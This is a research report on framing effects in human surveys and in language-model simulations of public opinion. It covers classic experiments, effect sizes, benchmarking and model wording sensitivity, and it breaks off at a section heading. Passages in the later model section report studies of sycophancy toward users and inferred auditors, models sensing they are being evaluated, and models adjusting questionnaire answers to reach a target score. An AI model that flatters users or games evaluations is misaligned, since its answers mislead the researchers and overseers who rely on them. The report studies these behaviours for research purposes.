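# Framing effects in language-model simulations of public opinion, and how to test for them

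## Framing, simulated respondents and three separate questions

A framing effect is a difference in answers between two wordings of the same question or scenario. Social scientists have documented such effects in human surveys since the mid-twentieth century. In the last few years, they have also begun putting survey questions to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and instructing them to answer as a described person would. They hope to learn cheaply what the public thinks, or would think. But researchers still have to choose how to word each question in a simulated survey, and that choice could affect the answers.

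For example, one version of a survey question states that under a proposed economic program, 95 percent of the workforce will have a job. The other version states that 5 percent will be unemployed. Both versions then ask whether the respondent supports or opposes the program.

A pollster would use the pair in an experiment. A random half of the sample reads the positive version, the other half reads the negative one, and the difference in support between the halves estimates how much the wording changes support. A modeler, starting without a sample, writes perhaps a thousand short descriptions of people, has a language model answer each version once per description, and gets two simulated levels of support. If a pollster has already run the human experiment, the modeler can compare the simulated and real levels for each wording.

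### What counts as framing

This report defines the framing effect as the answer under the positive wording minus the answer under the negative wording. If 60 percent of people support the program when they read about employment and 50 percent when they read about unemployment, the framing effect is 10 percentage points.

The employment example comes from *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001), which separated two literatures that share the word "framing." In equivalence framing, the two wordings state the same facts, so anyone who knows that 95 percent of the workforce has a job can work out that 5 percent does not. In emphasis framing, the wordings stress different considerations. In Druckman's example, people tend to support government spending on the poor when the question presents it as a way for poor people to get ahead, and to oppose it when the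 question presents it as a cause of higher taxes. Both descriptions may be true, but each gives the reader information that the other does not, so a person who dislikes taxes has a good reason to answer the two versions differently.

That excuse mostly doesn't apply to equivalence framing. A speaker who reports that two-thirds of voters favor a policy probably likes it better than one who reports that one-third oppose it, and listeners can notice the choice of wording. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) uses this example to explain how logically equivalent wordings can convey different information. Some pairs may not be equivalent at all. In the mid-1970s, 44 to 48 percent of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while only about 22 percent would "forbid" it. Druckman accepts such pairs as equivalence framing only where a researcher can establish that the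 wordings are equivalent.

The distinction affects which human results are available to compare with a model's. Brugman cites a review of framing experiments in political communication in which only about one frame in ten was an equivalence frame, so most of the results concern emphasis framing.

Several other features of surveys also change answers, and researchers can mistake their effects for framing if they design a study carelessly. One is question order. When pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist newspaper reporters, 36 percent said yes. Among people who had first answered whether a Communist country should let in American reporters, 73 percent said yes to the identically worded question. Druckman thinks this resembles emphasis framing if the two questions are treated as a single block, because the earlier question brings a norm of even-handedness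 to mind. A test of wording, though, has to keep the surrounding questions fixed.

Answer order affects models' answers more than one might expect. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) ran the same questions with the options in original and reversed order, and with and without letter labels. Under some methods of extracting an answer, the models' answers agreed poorly across versions, which suggests that the models favored certain options, such as the one labeled A, regardless of content.

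Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with any statement, is the most misleading of these because it can produce exactly the result that a framing effect would. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used eight survey statements about immigration, four favorable and four about harms such as crime and unemployment. They reversed the scores on the harm statements so that a high score always meant a favorable view. Someone who agreed with all eight would therefore appear favorable to immigration on half of the items and hostile on the other half. If the statements had been matched pairs, this gap would have looked like a framing effect. Asking "support or oppose?" about the same program under both wordings largely avoids this problem, because a tendency to say yes then raises support under both.

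### How a model answers a survey

The method goes back to *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which gave OpenAI's GPT-3 thousands of first-person backstories based on real participants in American surveys and compared the model's answers with the participants' own. The paper called this "silicon sampling." In three presidential elections, the simulated vote matched the reported one for 85 to 89 percent of people.

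A simulation begins with a persona, a description of one person that includes details such as age, race, party, education, churchgoing and state of residence. The modeler usually takes these descriptions from a real, representative survey, one persona per participant, because a model's training text over-represents some kinds of people. Using personas from a good survey corrects the mix of people, but it doesn't correct the answers if the model is wrong about, say, older rural women. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious variant, the "digital twin," for which the modeler supplies an archive of one individual's earlier survey answers or interview transcripts.

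The modeler adds one of the two wordings of the question, with its answer options, to the persona. Most researchers ask each question in a fresh session, which is slow. Lam and colleagues found this procedure in 66 of 75 preprints, while 17 asked for many answers in a single prompt (eight did both). A common motive is to keep earlier questions from influencing later answers. In framing studies, separate sessions also keep the model from receiving both wordings together. If it did, it could give matching answers simply because both were in the prompt, whereas each respondent in a split-sample experiment sees only one.

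The modeler then has to get an answer from the model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and generates text by drawing from those probabilities. The modeler can either record the text it generates or read the probabilities of the answer options directly. Argyle and colleagues read the probabilities for votes, recording how likely the model was to complete "In 2016, I voted for..." with each candidate's name.

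This choice can determine whether a framing effect shows up at all. Suppose that for one persona the model assigns "support" a probability of 62 percent under the positive wording and 55 percent under the negative one. Comparing the probabilities shows a shift of 7 percentage points. Drawing a single answer under each wording shows either no change or a complete reversal, so it takes many draws or many personas to estimate the shift. Always taking the more likely answer gives "support" both times and misses the shift. Argyle and colleagues used this last method to compare simulated votes with real ones. That is reasonable when the human answer is also a choice between two candidates, but it would be a poor way to look for small wording effects.

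Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods of getting survey answers from a model, using about 32 million simulated responses from ten models. Restricting the model's output to one of the listed options best matched individual people's answers overall, while having it write out a probability for every option best matched the spread of answers within groups. On two German election surveys, scores for matching individuals varied by more than 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, even among set-ups that beat a baseline of shuffled human answers.

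In the last step, aggregation, the modeler averages the answers over all personas, or over all personas of one kind, to get a simulated level of support for each wording. The whole process costs little. Lam and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer 27 questions thirty times for each of 2,012 Singaporean survey participants, and even the slow procedure cost about $600.

A simulated respondent is a model prompted to answer as a described person would. Its answer is a prediction about people, which may be wrong. The results look like a poll, but the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) now reserves the words "participant" and "respondent" for human beings in its *Code of Ethics* (2026).

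### Three questions

With two wordings, a set of personas and (ideally) a human benchmark, meaning the answers of real respondents, one can ask:

1. Do the simulated answers shift with the frame?
2. Do they shift in the same direction as human answers, and by the same amount?
3. Is the simulation more accurate under one frame than under the other?

The three questions are easy to confuse, but they require different evidence. A modeler can quickly test whether simulated answers shift with the wording by using the model alone. Testing whether they shift as people's answers do requires human answers to both wordings. The same human answers can be used to test whether the simulation is more accurate under one wording, by measuring how far the simulated answers are from the human ones under each wording and comparing the two distances.

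The three questions can have different answers, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose human support for the program is 60 percent under the positive wording and 50 percent under the negative one, and consider four simulations.

| | Support, positive wording (%) | Support, negative wording (%) | Framing effect (points) | Error, positive wording (points) | Error, negative wording (points) |
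|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 50 | 10 | | |
| Too favorable throughout | 70 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| No reaction to wording | 55 | 55 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Double reaction, centered correctly | 65 | 45 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Double reaction, correct on the positive wording | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

The simulation with no reaction to wording and the centered one with a double reaction both have errors of 5 points under each frame. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would find no difference between frames in either simulation and might conclude that wording does not matter to the model, which is true only of the first. The simulation that is too favorable throughout reproduces the human framing effect exactly but overstates support by 10 points under both frames. The two simulations with a double reaction both have a framing effect of 20 points, but only one of them is more accurate under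 the positive wording than under the negative.

If a simulated framing effect exactly equals the human one, the model's error in average support must be the same under both wordings. The share of individual people whose answers the model gets right can still differ between the wordings.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) tested simulated respondents with news frames on topics such as crime and health care. On one model, personas built from demographics alone closely reproduced the relative pattern of human effects but overstated their size more than fivefold. A simulated shift is also weak evidence that people shift at all, because a method that finds effects nearly everywhere will reproduce most of the real ones. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81 percent of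 the main effects found in people, but also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had *not* been significant in people.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that wording doesn't matter because the answers didn't shift. Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated respondents tend to answer some questions almost unanimously. If 98 percent of personas already support a program, a more flattering description can hardly raise the figure, so the lack of a shift may reflect that ceiling more than indifference to wording.

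### Who needs which answer

Pollsters use simulation mostly to test questionnaires before they pay for interviews. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task-force report for AAPOR, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) describe teams that run personas through a draft to catch ambiguous wording and broken question routing. They see serious risks in using simulated answers for anything beyond clearly labeled pretesting, pilot work or exploratory diagnostics. A pollster who wants to know whether two phrasings will produce different results needs the model's answers to shift much as people's would, because a model may react to a change in phrasing that would not affect people.

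*Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) reports that Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, who has drawn up rules for political parties, would permit simulated focus groups for testing a message or a stance when the decision is small and reversible, but not for a decision like entering an alliance. A party choosing between two slogans may only need the simulation to get the direction of the difference right. *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (eWEEK, 2025) describes another use, anticipating how rural voters would respond to a climate bill. An official doing this cares about the level of support, and would like to know whether describing the bill by its benefits gives a worse estimate than describing it by its costs. This is the accuracy question. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) found that synthetic surveys estimate the public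 mood badly to begin with.

Academic researchers want to use simulated respondents for pilot studies. Hullman and colleagues describe a "simulate-then-validate" approach, in which researchers use simulated results to help choose which experiment to run on people, but never as evidence. The size of the shift matters a great deal here, because the number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. If a pilot overstates a framing effect fivefold, a human sample planned from it will be about twenty-five times too small.

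## How large framing effects are in human surveys

To judge whether simulated respondents overreact to wording, a modeler needs to know how much people react to it. There is no standard figure. In the experiments described here, the effect of a wording change on people's answers ranged from undetectable to 50 percentage points.

### The disease problem

The best-known result comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in 1981 asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between a program that would save 200 people and a program with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The other group chose between the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would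 die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent of people who read about lives saved and 22 percent of those who read about deaths.

Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so the certain option looks better than the gamble. Similarly, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so the gamble looks better when the outcomes are described as deaths.

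The effect has replicated, though at a smaller size. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), usually called Many Labs, repeated the experiment with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, 25 of them American, and found an effect a little over half as large as the original. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, reran the problem and concluded that the effect survives precise wording. They were testing the psychologist David Mandel's suggestion that the result might be an artifact of loose wording, since "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists four replications and counts all of them as successes, including one from 2021 that used both real and hypothetical diseases.

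*Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) found a much smaller effect. In the fall of 2020, 1,000 Americans chose between two ways of loosening COVID-19 restrictions, with the same numbers and probabilities as in the original problem. The gap between the lives wording and the deaths wording was about 5 points and was not statistically significant. A third of the sample read a version that mentioned both lives and deaths, so roughly 330 people read each of the other two wordings, and the gap between them has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The result therefore rules out an effect of 50 points but not one of 10.

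It is unclear why the effect shrank. People in the middle of a pandemic may have thought harder about the choice and been less easily swayed, but those who knew someone who had died of COVID showed a larger gap (about 20 points) than those who did not (about 6). Only 134 people were in the bereaved group, so that difference may be chance. The new wording may also have contributed, because Gaines had changed the positive version to refer to saving 200 "of those 600 people," which accidentally made it easier to see that the two options were equal on average. Other researchers also tried the problem during 2020, some with the disease changed to COVID. Most of their eleven estimates were at least as large as the one from Many Labs, but none was as large as the original.

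### Risks, attributes and goals

In 1998 Irwin Levin, Sandra Schneider and Gary Gaeth argued that researchers had been lumping together three kinds of framing that work differently. In risky-choice framing, such as the disease problem, the options differ in risk, and the wording changes people's willingness to gamble. Few opinion polls ask people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Attribute framing describes one feature of something in positive or negative terms. For example, people rate ground beef more highly when it is labeled 75 percent lean than when it is labeled 25 percent fat. Goal framing presents either the benefits of taking an action or the harms of not taking it, as a leaflet on breast self-examination might.

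The earlier question about employment and unemployment is attribute framing, because it describes one feature of one program, so the 50-point effect in the disease problem is a poor guide to it. The direction of the effect can also differ between types. Positive wording usually makes people rate a thing more favorably in attribute framing, but negative wording is often more persuasive in goal framing, where results are less consistent.

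### Changing a single word

Some of the largest effects in opinion surveys come from swapping one word or label. In 1941 Donald Rugg asked Americans about speeches against democracy in two ways. Sixty-two percent said the speeches should not be allowed, but only 46 percent said they should be forbidden. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found the same asymmetry in the 1970s, as in the earlier example of the Communist speaker, and the Many Labs project also replicated it.

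This difference probably arises because "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow," so people who mildly dislike such speeches are unwilling either to allow them or to forbid them. A tendency to agree with any question can't explain it, because people who say yes to everything would both allow and forbid the speeches, which would narrow the gap.

The effect of the word "welfare" is larger still. Since the 1980s the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of Americans, has asked whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor," choosing the label at random for each respondent. Bansak (2018), in *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects*, reports that the share answering "too much" is 30 to 50 percentage points higher when the label is "welfare." *Assessing External Validity Over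 Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) used 20,783 answers from 1986 to 2010 to look for the groups in which the label had the least effect, and still found a significant effect in groups as small as a fifth of the sample.

The label affects Republicans more than other respondents. In Bansak's analysis, it raised the share answering "too much" by 42 points among Republicans and 33 points among everyone else. Adjusting for education, income, racial attitudes and other characteristics removed about half of that difference, so being a Republican may account for only part of it. A simulated persona that specifies little beyond party therefore leaves out some of what makes real people react to the label.

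Researchers disagree about whether this is equivalence framing. Bansak treats "welfare" as another label for public assistance to the poor. The political scientists Gregory Huber and Celia Paris have questioned whether people think of the same programs when they hear the two phrases. If they don't, some of the 30 to 50 point difference comes from people judging different programs.

### Giving people a reason

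Most political framing presents an argument. Hopkins and Mummolo (2017), in *Assessing the Breadth of Framing Effects*, tested four arguments on 3,318 American adults in December 2011, attributing each to an unnamed senator. Two called for tougher action against terrorism or crime, and two expressed distrust of the federal government's ability to improve health care or stimulate the economy. About a quarter of the sample (861 people) read no argument, while most of the others read two at different points in the survey. Everyone said whether federal spending on each of five issues should rise or fall, and the researchers scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for views closer to the argument's.

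The table shows how far each argument moved views on the issue it addressed, compared with a control group that read nothing. The last column gives the shift divided by the standard deviation of the control group's answers, a measure of how widely those answers varied.

| Argument about | Shift (points out of 100) | p-value | Standard deviation of answers | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
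| Terrorism | 4.0 | below 0.01 | 24 | 0.16 |
| Crime | 1.7 | 0.13 | 21 | 0.08 |
| Health care | 2.2 | 0.07 | 29 | 0.08 |
| Economic stimulus | 5.5 | below 0.01 | 33 | 0.17 |

The four shifts average about 0.12 standard deviations, and two of them are not clearly different from zero. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, whose simulated respondents overreacted to these same arguments, reports an average human shift of 0.10. That figure comes from a larger set of human answers, which includes a replication on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks.

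These small numbers are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Hopkins and Mummolo compared an argument with no argument, rather than a positive wording with a negative one. An experiment that compared an argument for more spending with an argument for less would combine two shifts and might well find a larger difference. We cannot tell from their data how much larger it would be, because all four arguments came from the conservative side.

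### Why answers shift

Researchers often describe the effect of an argument with a simple model in which an attitude is a weighted sum of considerations:

A = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + ...

Here each c is how favorably a person regards one consideration, and each w is how much that consideration counts when they answer. In Druckman's example, people's opinions about a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether the question presents it as a matter of free speech or public safety. Suppose someone scores free speech at +3 and the risk of disorder at −4. With equal weights of 0.5, the attitude comes to −0.5, slightly against the rally. If talk of free speech raises its weight to 0.7 and lowers the other to 0.3, the attitude becomes +0.9, even though the person has learned nothing new and dislikes disorder as much as before.

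A frame could change the weights in two ways. It may bring a consideration to mind, which researchers call accessibility, or make a consideration seem relevant to the question, which they call applicability. An argument can also persuade people in the ordinary sense, by telling them something they didn't know or changing how they regard a consideration. Most experiments cannot separate these effects.

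To narrow down the explanation, Hopkins and Mummolo looked at issues that the arguments did not mention. The terrorism argument moved views on crime spending by only 0.4 points. The crime argument moved views on terrorism spending by 3.0 points, and the health care argument moved views on stimulus spending by 2.7; both pairs of issues lend themselves to similar language. None of the arguments shifted views on aid to the poor by more than 1.2 points. This narrow pattern suggests that people were responding to the arguments' content, because arguments that worked mainly by reminding people of their party should have moved opinions on every partisan issue.

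### What weakens the effect

If framing works by changing weights, it should have little effect on people whose weights are already settled. Sophie Lecheler, Claes de Vreese and Rune Slothuus reported in 2009 that framing had large effects on an issue of low importance and none on an issue of high importance. The Hopkins and Mummolo results fit this reasonably well, since all of their issues were prominent in 2011 and the shifts were small. "Welfare" fits less well, because many Americans have strong opinions about it, yet changing the label shifts answers greatly. This is probably because those opinions are attached to the word itself.

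Opposing arguments also weaken framing. In experiments Dennis Chong and James Druckman published in 2007, people who read strong arguments on both sides of an issue tended to end up near the position their own values would suggest, as if they had read neither. A weak argument did little against a strong one, even when it was repeated. In a typical survey experiment, each person sees only one side, so the results probably overstate how far framing moves opinion in a real debate. This matters less for tests of question wording, because poll respondents also see only one wording.

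Framing effects also depend on cues about who supports a position. In a 2001 experiment, Druckman found that frames from a credible source, such as Colin Powell, changed opinions, while the same frames from the talk-show host Jerry Springer did not. In other experiments, Druckman attached party labels to the two programs in problems like the disease problem. Many partisans then chose their party's program, and the gain and loss wordings made less difference. A modeler who adds "a Democratic proposal" to a question for realism may therefore remove much of the human framing effect that the simulation should reproduce.

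These rules of thumb still don't predict individual results very well. In February 2022, researchers surveyed 1,444 adults in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, about "welcoming ordinances," local laws that limit police involvement in immigration enforcement, for example by forbidding the police to ask residents about their immigration status. Some respondents read that the purpose was to encourage immigrants to cooperate with the police, others read that it was to show a commitment to inclusivity, and the rest read no reason. Few people had probably thought much about these laws, so a stated reason should have been unusually likely to affect their answers.

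The two arguments had almost no effect on support. The argument about cooperation raised it by 0.05 standard deviations and the argument about inclusivity lowered it by 0.02, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, since Republicans' support was almost one standard deviation below Democrats', as expected if people were reading the questions. There was also no obvious sign that opposite reactions in different groups were canceling out. Across 60 comparisons, most of them within groups defined by characteristics such as age, party and worry about crime, the estimates varied about as much as expected by chance.

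The standard errors for the full sample were a little over 0.06, which gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers' figure of about 0.1 looks optimistic. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect, but it could easily have missed one the size of those in Hopkins and Mummolo's experiment, so it doesn't show that the effect is negligible.

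### The published average

Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing. They found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, negligible effects on behavior, and small effects in the more realistic experiments where frames competed. A medium effect is conventionally about half a standard deviation, around four times the average shift in Hopkins and Mummolo's experiment.

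Differences in design could explain some of this gap, but publication bias probably contributes, because experiments that find an effect are easier to publish. A survey of researchers who had written framing studies found that published null results usually appeared in the same papers as significant ones.

Amsalem and Zoizner cite two methods for dealing with publication bias. The first, trim-and-fill, relies on the scatter of estimates from small studies. If every study were available, these estimates should fall evenly on both sides of the average, so a shortage of small studies with weak results suggests that some were never published. The method estimates how many are missing, adds them as mirror images of the most extreme results on the other side, and recalculates the average. The second, the p-curve, uses only statistically significant results. If the effects are real, more p-values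 should be close to zero than just under 0.05.

Both corrections depend on assumptions about why the published results look as they do. Small studies might show larger effects because researchers ran them on topics where they expected wording to matter a lot, in which case filling in "missing" studies would overcorrect. A more reliable remedy is to repeat an experiment with a plan fixed in advance and report every sample. Many Labs did this, and it reduced the estimate of the most famous framing effect by nearly half. A modeler who takes the human benchmark from published averages should expect at least some of the same inflation.

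### Choosing a human benchmark

A human benchmark for one question therefore can't be used to test a simulation of another. The wording of the question matters more than the sample. Many Labs tested 13 effects, not all of them framing effects. Results for the same effect were similar from sample to sample, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of similarity within groups, where 1 is perfect) of 0.75. Samples had almost no consistent tendency to show large or small effects, with a correlation of 0.005. Replacing "welfare" with another word would probably change the benchmark more than replacing one set of students with another.

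The population also matters, particularly for political and religious questions. The party difference in reactions to "welfare" is one example. Another comes from a change in question format, which is not strictly framing. Funk (2019), in *How highly religious Americans view evolution depends on how they're asked*, reports that when one question asked whether humans had evolved and a second asked only those who said yes about God's role, 59 percent of Black Protestants said humans have always existed in their present form. When a single question covered both topics, 27 percent did. A benchmark from a sample with few religious people could miss most of such a shift. The personas and the human respondents should therefore come from the same population, and both should answer the same two wordings.

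The benchmark also has to be precise, which requires a large sample when the effect is small. The shift of 4.0 points after Hopkins and Mummolo's terrorism argument has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.7 to 6.3, so simulated shifts of 2 and 6 points would both be compatible with it. A pollster needs about 1,570 people per wording, or more than 3,100 interviews for two wordings, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a human effect of 0.10 standard deviations. A few dozen people per wording would be enough to detect the effect of "welfare," but a simulation that reproduces a shift that large may still be wrong about small ones.

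## How positive and negative wording changes a model's answers

A language model computes the probability of each answer from the exact text of the prompt, so almost any rewording will change those probabilities a little. Some rewordings cause large shifts in a consistent direction, which are harder to explain. The model may copy the political slant of the prompt, reproduce the results of an experiment described in its training text, favor a particular answer word, or respond to any new text, regardless of its content.

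Most of the evidence comes from models that answer without a persona. These experiments show how wording affects the model used in a simulation, but they do not simulate public opinion. Only a few studies varied both the wording and the persona.

### Why the same push moves some answers and not others

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent bare models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Some prompts asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and others whether it opposed it. The form of the question mattered most on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided. Huang describes the pattern with a logistic curve:

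p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here p is the probability that the model endorses the action. θ is how strongly the model favors the action, from −1 to 1, which Huang measured with separate rating questions. The form of the question shifts the answer by m, upward for one form and downward for the other, and s sets how gradually the answer changes from no to yes.

Suppose m is 0.1 and s is 0.2. If the model is undecided (θ = 0), it endorses the action 62 percent of the time under one form and 38 percent under the other, a gap of 24 points. If it already favors the action (θ = 0.6), the same push produces a gap of only 5 points, with endorsement at 97 and 92 percent.

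A small shift is therefore stronger evidence that a model is steady when the model was close to undecided. GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning turned off, barely reacted to the form of the question even though it was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, which is good evidence that it was steady. Gemini 3 Flash also shifted little on average, but this is weaker evidence because it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. Huang fitted this curve to approve/oppose questions, but the same arithmetic should apply to gain and loss wordings if they push answers in a similar way.

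### Copying the slant of the prompt

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of political wording. It covers ten bare models and 23 topic-country pairs, drawn from contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The models either answered on a five-point agree/disagree scale or wrote up to 50 words. Three of the ten models then scored the written answers without being told which model had produced them. Higher scores meant a position closer to the "pro" side of each issue, usually the liberal one.

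In one experiment, the researchers kept the policy fixed and changed the vocabulary. One pair of statements proposed military aid either to "the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion" or to "the Kiev regime in response to Russia's special military operation." All ten models' answers shifted toward the side whose vocabulary the statement used. In multiple choice, the shifts ranged from 0.16 to 1.55 points. The change of vocabulary moved the answer across the midpoint in 24 percent of multiple-choice pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 7 percent for the three closed models.

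Agreement bias can't explain these shifts, because both statements propose the same policy. But calling the war "unprovoked" makes a claim about it that calling it a "special military operation" doesn't, and that difference could justify a different answer.

The other wording experiment used premises, and its results are easier to misread. The models judged separate claims, such as that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, or that immigration depresses wages. The researchers reversed the scores on anti-side claims, so that disagreeing with one counted as a pro-side answer. On average, the open-weight models scored 4.29 on the pro-side claims and 2.47 on the anti-side ones. Reversing the 2.47 gives 3.53, and the gap of 0.76 counts as a premise effect, even though the average model took the pro side both times, agreeing firmly with the pro-side claims and disagreeing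 mildly with the anti-side ones. The largest premise effect in the multiple-choice format was 1.26 points, for Qwen 3.6 27B.

Topic-country pairs in which the models agreed with both sets of claims accounted for 38 percent of the gap for open-weight models and 16 percent for closed ones. The 1.26 points therefore do not show that a premise changed Qwen's view of a fixed policy by that much. The written answers have a similar problem, because the prompts were questions about *how* immigrants contribute more than they receive, or *how* immigration depresses wages. A model that answers such a question directly will sound as if it accepts the premise.

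The table gives the shifts for five of the ten models, in points on the five-point scale.

| Model | Vocabulary, multiple choice | Premise, multiple choice | Vocabulary, written | Premise, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.51 | 1.26 | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.55 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.69 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.18 |
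| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 1.79 |

Which models are most sensitive to wording depends on the type of wording change and the answer format. Qwen had the largest premise effect in multiple choice but the smallest vocabulary effect of any open-weight model. Gemini's multiple-choice answers hardly changed, but its written answers followed the premise closely.

Models may copy a question's slant because of associations in their training text, where people who write "Kiev regime" mostly oppose helping it. They may also have learned to agree with users, which is called sycophancy. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found evidence of sycophancy when they kept the question's wording the same and added a short biography of the user. Users who called themselves liberal got more liberal answers than those who called themselves conservative, by 0.61 to 1.48 points depending on the model.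 The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

These biographies begin "I am" and describe the person asking the question, whereas a persona in a simulation describes the person the model should answer as. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes this distinction between "I am" declarations and "You are" role-play instructions. *Framing the Narrative* therefore does not simulate the answers of the 2,700 people it describes.

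A model may adjust to its audience even when the prompt doesn't describe one. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires and varied only the stated identity of the asker. When no identity was stated, the models identified the asker as an auditor, a researcher or an academic. When asked which answer such a person would expect, they picked the option associated with Democrats 75 percent of the time. Loaded vocabulary might work partly by changing this implied audience, but neither study tested that.

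Copying was also uneven. Compared with neutral questions from national election surveys, pro-side prompts moved answers by 0.74 points and anti-side prompts by 0.23. A ceiling effect is unlikely to explain the difference, since most audits find that models lean liberal, which would leave them less room to move further in that direction. The comparison is rough, though, because the neutral questions were different items, not neutral versions of the same ones.

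### Acting out a famous experiment

Training text contains many descriptions of classic psychology experiments, including their results. A model that reproduces a famous framing effect may be reacting to the wording, or it may be repeating the answers it learned that participants give.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate these possibilities. Some prompts told the model which effect the experiment was testing, while others presented the same task as a routine exercise. Bose also compared the textbook version of each task with a version built from invented content. For framing, these were the disease problem and a fictional logistics failure. Bose ran the framing test on only one model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B.

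The framing effect here is the share of answers choosing the certain option under the gain wording minus the share choosing it under the loss wording. Without a persona or a label, this difference was 0.02 on both the disease problem and the invented one. When the prompt named the framing effect, the difference rose to 0.619 on the disease problem and 0.787 on the invented one. On the disease problem with the effect named, the model chose the certain option 99 percent of the time under the gain wording and 38 percent under the loss wording.

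The near-zero result is weaker evidence than it looks, because without the label the model chose the certain option almost every time under both wordings. This ceiling could have hidden a real sensitivity to wording. When Bose gave the model a skeptical persona, the share of certain choices in the unlabeled tasks fell to around 50 percent, which left plenty of room for a shift. The framing effect on the disease problem was still only 0.04, with a margin of error of roughly 0.11. On the invented problem it was −0.14, in the opposite direction from the effect in humans.

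Naming the experiment clearly affected the model's answers, but the reason is uncertain. If the model were recalling the published percentages, the effect should have been larger on the textbook problem, but Bose found the opposite. The model may have learned a general pattern in which participants in framing studies avoid risk when the wording mentions gains and accept it when the wording mentions losses. The label may also have hinted at what the experimenter wanted. Bose suggests giving the model the wrong label to see whether its behavior follows the label or the task, but did not run that test. Each version also used a single scenario, so the difference between 0.619 and 0.787 may come from details of the two stories.

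Another experiment in the same study gives stronger evidence of memorization. In Solomon Asch's conformity test, people hear others give an obviously wrong answer about the lengths of some lines, and they go along with it about a third of the time. When Bose named the test and gave the model an agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46 percent of trials with lines but only 4 percent with invented symbols. For gpt-oss-120B, the figures were 97 and 86 percent. The Llama result looks like recall of the original experiment, while gpt-oss-120B applied the behavior to new material.

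Models can infer that they are being tested even when the prompt doesn't mention a framing study. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues varied how many personality questions a model saw at once and found that models could infer that they were being evaluated. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires and found that they could recall the items, understood the scoring and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) contrasts this awareness with human experiments, where researchers usually don't tell participants the purpose.

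Changing the story in a famous problem can help show whether a model has memorized the answer. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) rewrote the trolley problem, a dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley, as an airplane crash with the same structure. Most of the models answered the two versions inconsistently. Memorization could explain this, but so could ordinary sensitivity to wording, since a new story changes many words at once. Either way, a simulation that passes on the disease problem may still fail on an unfamiliar policy question.

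### Leaning toward yes or no

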